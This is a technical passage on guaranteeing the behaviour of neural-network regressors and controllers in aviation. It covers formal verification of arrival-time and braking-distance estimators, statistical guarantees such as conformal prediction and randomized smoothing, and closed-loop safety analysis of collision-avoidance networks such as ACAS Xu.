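For the bearing, monotonicity means that the estimated remaining life should not rise as the signs of wear get worse. An engineer can express this as an ordinary verification problem by letting the inputs change only toward more wear and requiring that the output not exceed the original estimate. For an arrival estimator, the equivalent check would let the distance increase by up to 1 NM and require the new estimated arrival time to be no earlier than the original.

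This local version can hold even when the estimate moves the wrong way. For example, if the estimate rises by 20 seconds over the first half-mile and then falls by 15 seconds over the second, every point is still later than the original estimate, so the property holds despite the fall. Ruling out such cases requires comparing every pair of inputs, which takes two linked copies of the network and doubles the number of ReLUs.

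For the hand-worked network, the formulas in the table of four cases show directly whether y is monotonic in each input. The coefficient of x2 is never positive, so y never rises as x2 rises. The coefficient of x1 is positive in two cases, zero in one and −6 in the other, so y is not monotonic in x1. At x2 = 0.1, raising x1 from −0.1 to 0.05 lowers y from 0 to −0.9, and raising it further to 0.1 raises y to −0.7. The output stays within its permitted range throughout, so a range proof alone would not reveal this behaviour.

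*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Collins team verified the estimator. The team replaced requirements on the whole input space with local properties around test points, then combined abstract interpretation, the family of set-based methods that includes interval propagation and linear relaxation, with simulations that looked for counterexamples. As at Airbus, proof and search complemented each other, since a failed proof doesn't show whether the property is false or the limits are too loose.

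The team concluded from its numerical results that the approach was applicable to this estimator. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* reports that formal methods can provide evidence of stability, robustness and intended behaviour for some of the agency's proposed certification objectives. It adds that the tools need further development to handle larger models and high-dimensional inputs. ForMuLA is good evidence that engineers can write useful requirements for an aviation regressor in a form that a verifier accepts. It is weaker evidence about flight functions, because a maintenance estimate leaves time for a slow check and for a person to review it.

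### Tools and network size in 2026

Verification tools compete every year on shared problems, including the Collins bearing networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN came first in the main track, solving 3,164 problems (1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples). Vibecheck, which its developers built largely by directing AI coding tools, came a close second with 3,108. The best tools all run linear relaxation on graphics processors and split cases where necessary.

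Aviation networks with a few numeric inputs are now small for this field. The ACAS Xu test set contains 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. The original verification took seconds to days per property, and some runs never finished, whereas the competition allows 116 seconds. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues have applied an exact verifier to two Boeing systems. *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation* covers abstract interpretation for braking-distance models.

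On many problems, formal verification can handle networks larger than the few thousand neurons that *Bounding the Black Box* gives as its practical limit. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases and does not set a maximum network size. The verification competition includes an image network with 138 million parameters, with problems that range from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. A one-pixel change leaves most ReLUs fixed as on or off, so difficulty depends on the size of the input set as well as the size of the network.

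Other results in the same report show that scale remains a serious obstacle. Kaulen tested α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them easier to verify. With up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties, the tool neither proved nor disproved 2,994 of them, or about 5%. On the worst network, it proved robustness for 60% of the test images and ran out of time on 14%, which an engineer therefore cannot count as safe.

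Verifiers also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, one for the winner, and none for five other tools. One set of test problems contains hidden counterexamples that are hard to find with gradient searches, so a tool that reports one of those properties as proved is wrong. The organizers eventually want every proof to be in a form that a separate program can check. Until then, running two independently written verifiers on the same property is a sensible precaution, although both may misread the model file or the property in the same way.

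### From test points to the whole operating domain

The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated range of conditions and inputs in which a learned component must work. A proof of local stability covers every input in one small box, but a test set provides only a limited number of boxes. Cofer (2023), in the Collins presentation *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, lists behaviour between known data points as a separate concern. In the Airbus study, if each load's box covered a tenth of its operating range, one box would fill only one part in 10²¹⁶ of the ODD, and a thousand boxes would fill at most one part in 10²¹³.

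Full coverage is realistic when there are few inputs. For an arrival estimator that uses only distance, from 10 to 300 NM, and speed, from 150 to 500 knots, boxes 2 NM wide and 20 knots high would cover the entire domain with 2,610 proofs. CROWN took 3.3 milliseconds per point on the smaller-effort Airbus network, and at that rate all 2,610 proofs would take less than ten seconds. Thirteen inputs with ten intervals each would produce 10 trillion boxes, which would take about 1,000 years at the same rate.

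Stability proofs that cover the whole domain do not prove that the estimates are accurate. Suppose an estimate is wrong by 20 seconds at the centre of a box, the proof limits its change to 60 seconds within the box, and the right answer changes by up to 37 seconds. The error elsewhere in the box could then be as large as 117 seconds. If the network is a surrogate for an existing calculation, an engineer can get a tighter result by verifying the difference between the two, provided the calculation is simple enough to bound above and below with linear functions. Arrival-time estimators have no such reference calculation.

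If-then properties do not need test points. For an aircraft 100 to 120 NM away flying at 380 to 420 knots, the simple arrival formula gives 14.3 to 18.9 minutes, so an engineer could require the learned estimate to stay between 14 and 20 minutes. A set of such rules could cover the whole input domain. However, wider input ranges are harder to verify and require wider output ranges, which would allow many errors large enough to matter to an arrival planner.

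Another option, which Cofer suggests for simple systems, is to make the domain finite by rounding inputs to values that engineers have tested. With distance rounded to the nearest mile and speed to the nearest 10 knots, the two-input estimator has 10,476 possible inputs, and a computer can test them all. At 120 NM and 400 knots, rounding would add an error of up to 18 seconds. Cofer expects small networks with a few bounded numeric inputs to be the first candidates for the most critical uses, partly because engineers may be able to show that nothing unintended happens between data points.

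Kirov and colleagues left for future work a detailed study of their step from global to local properties, including bounds on what that step misses. A later Collins talk, *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière), presents a method for bounding a network's error on unseen data with the mathematical certainty an ODD requires, rather than at a statistical confidence level.

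### Proofs and the code that runs

Most verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In single precision, a common 32-bit number format, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot hold 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order of additions from one run to the next, so the same input can produce slightly different outputs. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that such differences can produce counterexamples to results from two verifiers.

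Rounding error usually has a tiny effect on certificates for ordinary networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examined three normally trained image classifiers and found false certificates only for input changes of about 0.000002 or less. A search of the test images found none at the perturbation sizes researchers normally study. An arrival estimator has an even larger margin for rounding error. Near 18 minutes, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about 0.0001 seconds apart, so a thousand rounding errors of that size, all in the same direction, would add up to about an eighth of a second.

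Someone who controls a network's weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate a verifier's certificates. Murray added one million to every unit in a classifier's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the change has almost no effect, but it increased the rounding errors about a million times. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect features of the computer they run on and change their behaviour in response, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the change.

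A verifier can account for rounding. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a relaxation method that covers every rounding mode and order of operations, but it doubles the memory and more than doubles the arithmetic. In Murray's tests at single precision, that method lost most of its certificates on most of the models. Murray instead calculates separately how far rounding can move the output. The same approach works for a regressor. If rounding can change y by at most 0.01, and the engineer proves that y stays between −0.99 and 2.59 in exact arithmetic, then the running code stays between −1.0 and 2.6.

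The installed software can differ from the verified model in more than rounding. The Singapore arrival model uses a table to convert raw values to ranks before they reach the network, so a proof about the network alone applies to a limit of 1 NM and 10 knots only if the engineer converts that limit with the same table. Compressing the weights to fit a small computer produces a different function, which needs its own proof. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores every number with a set number of decimal or binary places, makes the deployed calculation easier to verify because its maximum rounding error is known. An airborne computer that always executes the same instructions in the same order still rounds, but its results do not vary between runs.

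## Statistical guarantees against attack and chance

Statistical methods only require running the model many times, so they work on almost any regressor, whereas formal verification requires the model's weights and can take too long on a large network. Statistical methods can support two kinds of guarantee, and a model can have either without the other. A guarantee against chance limits how often the error exceeds the tolerance on ordinary flights, while a guarantee against attack limits how far any change in the perturbation set can move the output.

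### Failure rates from testing

Suppose a model exceeds its tolerance on a fraction p of ordinary flights. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate that a clean run rules out with 95% confidence, a tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n limit, where n is the number of tests, is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996) rounded up. With no failures, 300,000 tests support a claimed failure rate no lower than 1 in 100,000. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n. Some aviation safety targets are as strict as one in a billion, which would take 3 billion tests without a failure.

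The tests must also be independent. The Singapore arrival model produces an estimate every second, but successive estimates for one aircraft share wind, runway and route. If each flight counts as one test, the four days of test data contain roughly 1,070 tests, and even passing all of them would only show that the failure rate is below about 1 in 360. At 8,300 arrivals a month, collecting 300,000 flights would take three years, and traffic and procedures would change in the meantime.

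The 3/n limit assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, which is false when an attacker chooses them. For example, 300,000 random tests would almost certainly miss the boosted-tree fault that occupies one part in 1.6 billion of the perturbation set, but an attacker who knows where it is can make the model fail every time.

### Arrival times as ranges

A developer can have the model predict a range of arrival times instead of counting failures. *Probabilistic Prediction of Estimated Time of Arrival* (Förster and Fricke, 2024) compared four such models on flights into Phoenix, from entry into the terminal area to landing. The best was a mixture density network, a neural network that outputs the weights, centres and widths of several bell curves. The weighted sum of these curves gives a probability for every arrival time and can have two peaks, so it could represent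 the two clusters of western arrivals at Changi.

A 90% range should contain the actual landing time on 90% of flights. Förster and Fricke trained the network on 16 days of data from August 2022. Its ranges contained the landing time on slightly fewer than 90% of flights in a test week later that month, and on far fewer in the first week of December. They consider even the August shortfall usually unacceptable for safety-critical use. The ranges were wider for higher and faster aircraft, which tend to be farther from landing, but hardly changed with the wind. Sixteen summer days may have included too little rough weather for the network to learn its effect.

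### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction corrects the width of a range using flights that played no part in training:

1. Run the trained model on N past flights and record the size of each error.
2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (N + 1)(1 − m), rounded up, where m is the permitted miss rate.
4. Give every new estimate a range of plus or minus that error.

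With 999 flights and a miss rate of 5%, the 950th smallest error sets the range. If that error is 140 seconds (an invented figure), each range runs from 140 seconds before the estimate to 140 seconds after it. A new flight's error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places among all the errors, so it has a 95% chance of falling within the first 950. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses this result to decide when to issue an alert. It states that the only assumption is that the flights are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The model does not have to be accurate, but an inaccurate one gets wide ranges.

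Förster and Fricke did not use conformal prediction. Calibrating on late August flights would probably have corrected the August shortfall, but not the December one, because winter flights are not exchangeable with summer flights. An adaptive version of conformal prediction widens the ranges after misses and narrows them after successes. *Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction* tested it on about two years of operational data, forecasting traffic demand rather than individual arrival times. The adaptive ranges stayed closer to their 90% target than ranges with a fixed calibration, but they widen only after misses have happened.

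The guarantee is also an average over all flights. If a quarter of the traffic comes from the west, a 95% range could contain the landing time for only 83% of those flights and 99% of flights from the other three directions.

A prediction range can extend further on one side of the estimate than the other. *Conformal Prediction for Regression Models with Asymmetrically Distributed Errors* (2024), which concerns aircraft navigation during landing, keeps the sign of each error and divides the permitted share of values outside the range between the two sides. An arrival planner with a stricter limit on early estimates than on late ones could use the same method.

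### Airbus's shifted braking distances

Airbus used calibration data to bias its braking-distance surrogate toward overestimates, because a runway-overrun alert based on too short a distance may not sound when it is needed.

The team trained a network on 544,000 cases and ran it on another 181,000 for calibration. They found the largest under-estimate among the calibration cases and added that amount to every predicted distance.

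The method uses the same calibration data to choose the shift and to measure its success, which would invalidate an ordinary statistical limit. The limit Ducoffe presents remains valid because it holds for every possible shift at once. It caps the under-estimation rate at 4 in 10,000, with one chance in a billion that an unlucky calibration set makes the limit false. The rate of 1 in 100,000 or less given earlier was observed on 181,000 separate test cases, which means at most one under-estimate, and the proved limit is 40 times higher.

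The shifted network's typical errors were about four times as large as an ordinary network's. Its mean squared error was 94, compared with 112 and 142 for shifted networks trained in two simpler ways. Its training penalty included an estimate of the later shift, to make that shift smaller. Penalizing under-estimates more heavily during training, without a shift, barely helped, and the network still under-estimated in 53% of cases.

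Guaranteeing an over-estimate with certainty reduces accuracy far more than a statistical guarantee does. Ducoffe also reports a network built to over-estimate braking distance everywhere, on the assumption that this distance always rises with speed. Its root-mean-square error was 445.7, compared with 3.3 for a network without the constraint.

The statistical limit applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration cases, and Ducoffe warns that its meaning depends on the choice of input domain. If one in a thousand sampled cases involved a short, wet runway, the network could under-estimate on 40% of those landings and still have a failure rate of 4 in 10,000.

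### Median smoothing

For a guarantee against attack, randomized smoothing changes the model's output instead of measuring its errors. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, developed a version for regressors called median smoothing. The software makes many copies of the input, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the median output. If an attacker then changes the input by at most r, the smoothed output stays between two percentiles of the noisy outputs around the original input:

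Φ(−r/σ) and Φ(r/σ)

Here Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile of the bell curve, and r is the size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared components. The percentiles are about the 31st and 69th when r is half of σ, and about the 16th and 84th when r equals σ.

The proof depends on how much the clouds of noise around the original and attacked inputs overlap. Suppose 31% of the noisy outputs are later than 18 minutes 40 seconds, which makes that time the 69th percentile. If an attack moves the centre of the cloud by half a standard deviation, the two clouds still overlap enough that at most 50% of the outputs can be later than that time. The median therefore cannot exceed 18 minutes 40 seconds. This holds for any model, including transformers and boosted trees.

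In the running example, with units of 1 NM and 10 knots, the corner of the perturbation set is about 1.4 units from the original input. With σ at 2.8 units, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8 NM and 28 knots. The exact arrival formula then gives outputs with a standard deviation of about 80 seconds, and their 31st and 69th percentiles lie about 40 seconds either side of the median. The formula's true worst error is 37 seconds, so the 40-second guarantee is only slightly loose. The guarantee covers the whole change in output, including the unavoidable error. If all thirteen inputs of the Singapore model could change by one unit, the corner would be 3.6 units away. Adding noise only to the inputs that an attacker controls avoids this growth.

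Chiang and colleagues chose the median because extreme outputs can shift a mean a long way. The basic guarantee for a mean requires known limits on the output. If estimates can range from 0 to 60 minutes and their mean is 18, the guarantee only ensures that the mean stays between about 9 and 29 minutes under the same attack.

The median also handles clustered predictions better than the mean does. Suppose the estimator predicts 40 minutes for 80% of the noisy copies of a western arrival and 46 minutes for the other 20%. The mean is 41.2 minutes, a time at which no such flight lands. The median is 40, and so are the 31st and 69th percentiles, so no attack of the size covered by those percentiles can move the smoothed estimate. If the split is 60 to 40, the 69th percentile is 46 minutes, and the guarantee allows a jump of six minutes.

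### The cost of smoothing

Nobody can calculate the percentiles exactly for a complex model, so the software estimates them from a sample. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies of each image, so each prediction took 2,000 times as much computation. The extra computation is less of a problem for arrival times, because smoothing the predictions for 40 aircraft every second would take 80,000 model runs per second, about a tenth of the Singapore model's capacity.

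Sampling also loosens the guarantee. To be 99.999% sure of covering the true 69th percentile with 2,000 copies, the software must use roughly the 74th percentile of the sample. In the running example, this raises the limit from 40 to about 51 seconds.

The larger drawback of smoothing is lost accuracy. Chiang and colleagues tested it on detectors that draw boxes around objects in photographs. Smoothing lowered one detector's average precision, a score that combines missed objects and false detections, from 48.66% to 31.93% on unaltered images. The score guaranteed under attack was only 4.21%, but an actual attack reduced the share of objects found by just 1.1%, so the guarantee was probably very loose. The loss for an arrival estimator would depend on how sharply the right answer changes with the inputs, since noise of 28 knots blurs real differences in speed. Smoothing is harder inside a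 control loop because each output affects the next input.

### Higher-order certificates

In July 2026, Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, returned to the mean but replaced the fixed output range with measurements of the model near the input. They estimate the variance C of the noisy outputs and the steepness G of the smoothed model, which is the length of its gradient. An attack of size r can then move the mean by at most

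√(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(r²/σ²) − 1 − r²/σ²) + r·G

The first term covers variation that the slope does not explain, and the last term is the change expected from a steady slope. In the running example, nearly all the variation comes from the slope, so the limit is about 40 seconds, compared with about 43 seconds for a limit that uses the variance alone.

Zhang and Frank's tightest version also uses the mean and known output limits. They compared it with α-smoothing, an earlier method that discards extreme noisy outputs before averaging, on two tasks that don't involve aircraft data. On a network that estimates the angle of a rotated handwritten digit, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the new method guaranteed stability against attacks 1.76 times as large on average. On a network that estimates age from a photograph, with a tolerance of six years, the ratio was 2.6, and α-smoothing guaranteed nothing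 for 59 of 100 faces.

These certificates depend on statistical approximations that are accurate only for large samples. In a check of 100 digits, a gradient attack broke two of the guarantees. That is consistent with the 95% confidence level used, but this level may be too low for continuous operation. At 95%, an airport system making 3.5 million estimates a day could issue about 170,000 invalid guarantees daily. At the 99.999% that Chiang and colleagues used, the figure would be about 35 for each of the two limits.

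### Smoothing on road trajectories

Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to aircraft data in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*. They smoothed two models that predict the paths of cars, using only 20 noisy copies of each track. They added noise either to the recorded positions or to control inputs such as acceleration, from which the software recalculated the positions. Adding noise to the controls keeps each track physically possible, which would also suit aircraft reports in which position and speed must agree.

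The table shows results for German roundabouts. The error is the average distance between the predicted and actual paths. The attacks could alter a car's recorded track by up to 1 metre.

| Model | Smoothing noise | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | None | 0.12 m | 6.34 m |
| Trajectron++ | Positions, 0.25 m | 0.34 m | 2.71 m |
| Trajectron++ | Controls, 0.25 m, also in training | 0.38 m | 1.10 m |
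| Trajectron++ | Controls, 1 m | 0.79 m | 10.09 m |
| ADAPT | None | 0.54 m | 0.75 m |
| ADAPT | Controls, 0.25 m | 0.49 m | 0.57 m |

Smoothing with well-chosen noise greatly reduced the damage attacks did to Trajectron++, but it roughly tripled the error on unaltered tracks. Badly chosen noise made predictions under attack worse than they were without smoothing. ADAPT improved in both conditions. Schumann and colleagues measured these improvements against particular attacks and did not calculate certificates, so a stronger attack might do more damage.

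### Guarantees that combine chance and attack

Conformal prediction assumes that new flights resemble the calibration flights, which no longer holds when only the new flights are attacked. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) shows that imperceptible changes to the input can drastically reduce the share of predicted ranges that contain the right answer. Extending the range at each end by the largest shift an attack can cause restores the guarantee. If a smoothed estimator has a conformal range of plus or minus 140 seconds and no permitted attack can move its estimate by more than 40 seconds, a range of plus or minus 180 seconds still contains the landing time on at least 95% of flights.

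The limit on the shift can come from several sources. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks with a limited Lipschitz constant, and *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a formal-verification method for regressors. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, calibrate on attacked data instead. They found that calibrating with one attack could keep the miss rate near its target over a range of attack strengths, although this presumably requires real attacks to resemble the one used for calibration.

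Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, study how often an ordinary case is vulnerable to any attack within a set limit. Their models predict a band of values, and a region of permitted changes surrounds each data point. They count the training points whose region extends outside the band, plus those that touch its edge during training. From this count and the size of the training set, they use a scenario-based analysis to calculate upper and lower bounds on the share of future cases that are vulnerable, without separate test data.

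They applied it to flights of a remotely piloted, 5.5% scale NASA aircraft that pilots deliberately stalled. The model predicts lift from the angle of attack and the sideslip angle (how far the nose points away from the direction of flight). They trained it on 1,350 points from 12 flights and based the permitted changes on differences between flights, so the "attack" was natural variation.

| Measure | Ordinary design | Robust design |
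|---|---|---|
| Half-width of the band (lift coefficient) | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Training points counted | 108 of 1,350 | 14 of 1,350 |
| Limits on the share of vulnerable cases | 4.8–12.0% | 0.2–2.9% |
| Points outside the band on four other flights | 1.92% | 0.34% |

Widening the band by 18% cut the upper limit by three quarters. The limits hold with 99.99% confidence if the points are independent. Campi and colleagues chose the points at random to approximate independence, but because they came from only 12 flights, they may share errors that another flight would not have.

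The theory covers support vector regression and other methods that train by convex optimization, but not neural networks or boosted trees. For those models, an engineer can combine proofs with the 3/n rule. If a verifier proves local stability at all of 1,000 independently chosen flights, then with 95% confidence no more than 0.3% of similar flights are vulnerable to an attack within the perturbation set. The Airbus stress network was unstable at 442 of 1,000 points, which would imply a vulnerable share of about 41% to 47% if the points were independent.

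Even a 0.3% share of vulnerable flights is reassuring only if the attacker cannot choose which flight to attack. Changi's 8,300 monthly arrivals could include about 25 vulnerable flights, and an attacker with a copy of the model could wait for one.

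## Learned functions in flight control

In flight control, a learned function's output moves the aircraft and so changes the function's next input. This feedback may correct an error or make it grow, and a limit on the error at a single instant does not show which will happen.

### How errors build up or cancel

Suppose an aircraft is e metres to the right of its intended path. Once a second, a learned controller commands a move to the left of k times that distance, and each command is wrong by up to half a metre. One second later, the distance is

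e′ = (1 − k)·e + c, where c lies between −0.5 and 0.5

| Strength of correction, k | Commands always 0.5 m wrong in the same direction | Commands 0.5 m wrong, changing direction every second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Drifts 30 m in a minute | Stays within 0.5 m |
| 0.2 | Settles 2.5 m off the path | Settles to swings of 0.28 m |
| 1.8 | Settles 0.28 m off the path | Settles to swings of 2.5 m |
| 2.1 | Swings grow without limit | Swings grow without limit |

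The commands are equally accurate in every row. At k = 0.2, a steady error pushes the aircraft sideways until it is 2.5 metres off the path, where the correction of 0.2 × 2.5 metres cancels the error. At k = 1.8, the aircraft overshoots to the other side of the path every second, and an alternating error adds to each overshoot. Above k = 2, each overshoot is larger than the last. The most damaging sequence of errors therefore depends on the whole loop, and an adversary who knows the loop can choose it.

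### What a learned part can command

| Learned part | Output | Effect on the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| State or parameter estimate | A quantity such as airspeed or runway friction | None directly, but a conventional controller relies on it |
| Adaptive term | A correction added to a conventional controller's command | Moves the control surfaces, within any limit on the correction |
| Complete policy | Commands for elevator, ailerons, rudder and sometimes throttle | Full control of the motion |
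| Landing or avoidance decision | One of a few options, such as abandoning a landing | A manoeuvre that a pilot or autopilot then flies |

Emami, Castaldi and colleagues distinguish indirect from direct neural control in their book-length survey, *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (November 2026). Both approaches model the aircraft's state x as changing at the rate f(x) + g(x)·u, where u is the command. In indirect control, a network estimates the unknown functions f and g, and a conventional formula calculates the command from them. In direct control, the network produces the command itself.

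Many adaptive networks keep learning in flight, so a proof about frozen weights does not cover them. Engineers instead try to prove that the learning rule keeps the tracking error and the weight errors bounded. Emami and colleagues warn that fast learning in direct control can produce excessively strong commands, which may drive the control surfaces to their limits or excite motions that the design model omits.

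A complete policy usually comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a common version in which an actor network chooses the commands and a critic network estimates the expected reward. Training takes thousands to millions of simulated interactions. *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022) applies reinforcement learning to a detailed simulation of a Cessna Citation 500 business jet, in which the controller commands the elevator, ailerons and rudder 100 times a second. The simulation assumes ideal sensors, so it provides no evidence about how the controller handles false inputs.

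### Flight tests since 1999

NASA and Boeing flew neural networks on a modified F-15B fighter between 1999 and 2008. The first flights used pre-trained networks to estimate how the aircraft responds to its controls. From 2003 the networks updated these estimates in flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of them.

A second phase, flown from 2006 to 2008, added a direct adaptive network to a conventional control law. Engineers compared flights with and without the network in tests of structural damage and control-surface faults. According to Emami and colleagues, the network improved pitch control after structural damage. With control-surface faults, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional pilot-induced roll oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other. The engineers later reduced the network's sensitivity,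 partly by adding dead zones in which small errors caused no learning, and reported much better results in 2009. In its next project, NASA aimed for simpler adaptive controllers that engineers could verify more thoroughly.

Learned controllers have since flown on small drones. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes field experiments with a controller that holds a drone's pitch and roll. Emami and colleagues write that developers typically train such controllers in simulation. Other researchers still list differences between simulation and reality among the main obstacles, so Emami and colleagues are too optimistic in writing that the controllers are then "seamlessly transferred" to real vehicles.

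### Boeing's landing-rejection network

At an airport without a control tower, the crew of a landing aircraft must watch for vehicles and other aircraft on the ground. Boeing built a small neural network that decides when to abandon a landing. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues verified the network with Venus, an exact verification tool that uses mixed-integer programming.

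The network has eight inputs: the landing aircraft's two position coordinates, heading and speed, and the same four values for another vehicle, called the intruder. Two layers of 128 units produce a collision probability. If the probability for any intruder exceeds 0.75, the aircraft climbs away for another approach.

The continuous output therefore matters only for the yes-or-no decision of whether it reaches 0.75, so the tolerance depends on the input. A probability of 0.95 can fall by 0.20 without changing the decision, but 0.76 can fall by only 0.01. Venus could not handle the last step of the network, which converts a sum z into the probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The team instead applied an equivalent threshold to z, which is at least ln 3, or about 1.10, exactly when the probability is at least 0.75.

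The test covered 50 safe cases and 50 collision cases, all of which the network had classified correctly. Every input could change by up to ε.

| ε | Safe cases in which the decision could change | Collision cases in which the decision could change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| 1 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 |
| 1.5 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 50 |

All the failures are dangerous because they occur in collision cases, where a changed decision lets the landing continue. In a safe case, a changed decision would cause an unnecessary second approach. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that larger changes may make landing safe, in which case the decision should change. This could explain the three extra failures at 1 and 1.5, but it is less convincing for the two cases that already fail at 0.05, which probably lie close to the threshold. A threshold below 0.75 would protect such cases but lead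 to more abandoned landings.

The team also changed one input at a time by up to 1. Changing the intruder's speed could reverse 3 of 50 collision decisions, and changing each of the other inputs could reverse 1. Speed plausibly matters most, because a slower intruder may not reach the runway in time to collide, but a difference of two cases could be chance. The study applies the same ε to positions, headings and speeds without giving units, so an engineer cannot compare ε with a real sensor's accuracy.

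The training data came from a simplified two-dimensional simulation of a 10-by-10-kilometre area. It modelled the landing aircraft on a Cessna 208 and treated ground vehicles as massless cars. The proofs hold for the network regardless of its training data, but they do not show that its probabilities are right at a real airport. They also cover only a single decision, but the network runs repeatedly during an approach. A later output might correct a missed rejection if enough time remains to climb away.

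### Why safe steps can add up to an unsafe flight

An avoidance system might advise a left turn, a right turn one second later, and then a left turn again. Either turn would avoid the other aircraft if the pilot kept to it, but alternating between them would keep the pilot's aircraft close to its original course. A check of each output on its own would pass all three.

Julian and Kochenderfer built networks to resemble the ACAS X family. When they allowed position errors of 5%, the networks could issue either a strong left or a strong right turn in many situations, and the researchers could not rule out repeated reversals that end in a collision. They describe one-step properties, such as turning right when an intruder approaches from the left, as "only sanity checks".

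Reachability analysis follows every state that the aircraft could enter:

1. Divide all possible encounters into small cells, and use a network verifier to find every advisory that the network could issue in each cell.
2. Mark all cells in which an encounter can begin.
3. For each marked cell and each possible advisory, calculate where the aircraft could be one second later, allowing for variation in how the pilot responds. Mark every cell that this region touches.
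4. Repeat until the analysis marks a collision cell or the set of marked cells stops changing.

If the set stops changing without including a collision cell, no collision can ever occur under the assumed behaviour.

Julian and Kochenderfer analyzed a system that advises climbs and descents. The analysis used 653,600 cells and 52.5 million verifier queries, and took 5.5 hours of processor time. It assumed that the intruder flies level. A near miss means less than 100 feet of vertical separation once the aircraft are horizontally close. With the expected pilot accelerations, vertical separation at that point was at least 390 feet. It was at least 101 feet when accelerations could differ from the expected values by up to 5 feet per second squared, but the proof failed when they could differ by 6.

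The proof also failed with a three-second pilot delay. The pilot might climb on an old advisory after the system had switched to "descend", pass through the intruder's altitude and cause another reversal. Limiting the surrounding logic to one reversal per encounter restored safety without changing the networks.

As with interval propagation, a failed proof can be a false alarm. Here this happens because the analysis assumes that any advisory possible somewhere in a cell is possible everywhere in it, which adds paths the real aircraft could never fly.

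### Harmless violations

An error in a single step does not always matter. In the path-following example with k = 0.2, a 5-metre error in one command is ten times the limit, but feedback reduces the resulting deviation to about half a metre within ten seconds.

Julian and Kochenderfer's turning system detects intruders up to 50,000 feet away. They showed that the aircraft avoids a collision if the encounter begins anywhere outside a circle that reaches about 11,600 feet ahead of it and 2,000 feet behind. Bad advice while the intruder is outside that circle would therefore do no harm, as long as the advice is good once the intruder reaches it.

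In *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) defined the region in which each advisory is safe, then searched for advisories issued outside it and found thousands. The count does not show how many would lead to a collision in flight, because an aircraft that follows the network's earlier advice may never reach some of the states in which these unsafe advisories occur.

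### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu, the drone version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system, is the standard test case in this field. Most published proofs about its neural networks concern single outputs, but *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) examines the full control loop.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to advisories and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. It worked backward from collisions rather than forward from every starting point. It divided all collision states into 1,267,200 groups and calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. It then ran the networks at rounded values of those earlier states to check whether the advisory matched the one that led to the collision. This step was repeated until no possible earlier states remained or the search reached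 a starting point beyond the system's range of 60,760 feet.

The search usually found a collision in under a minute. The original networks, without rounding, also produced collisions from the same starting points. In one case, the drone was already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the measured angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, so the physical situation had barely changed. The jump is probably a fault in how the software represents angles.

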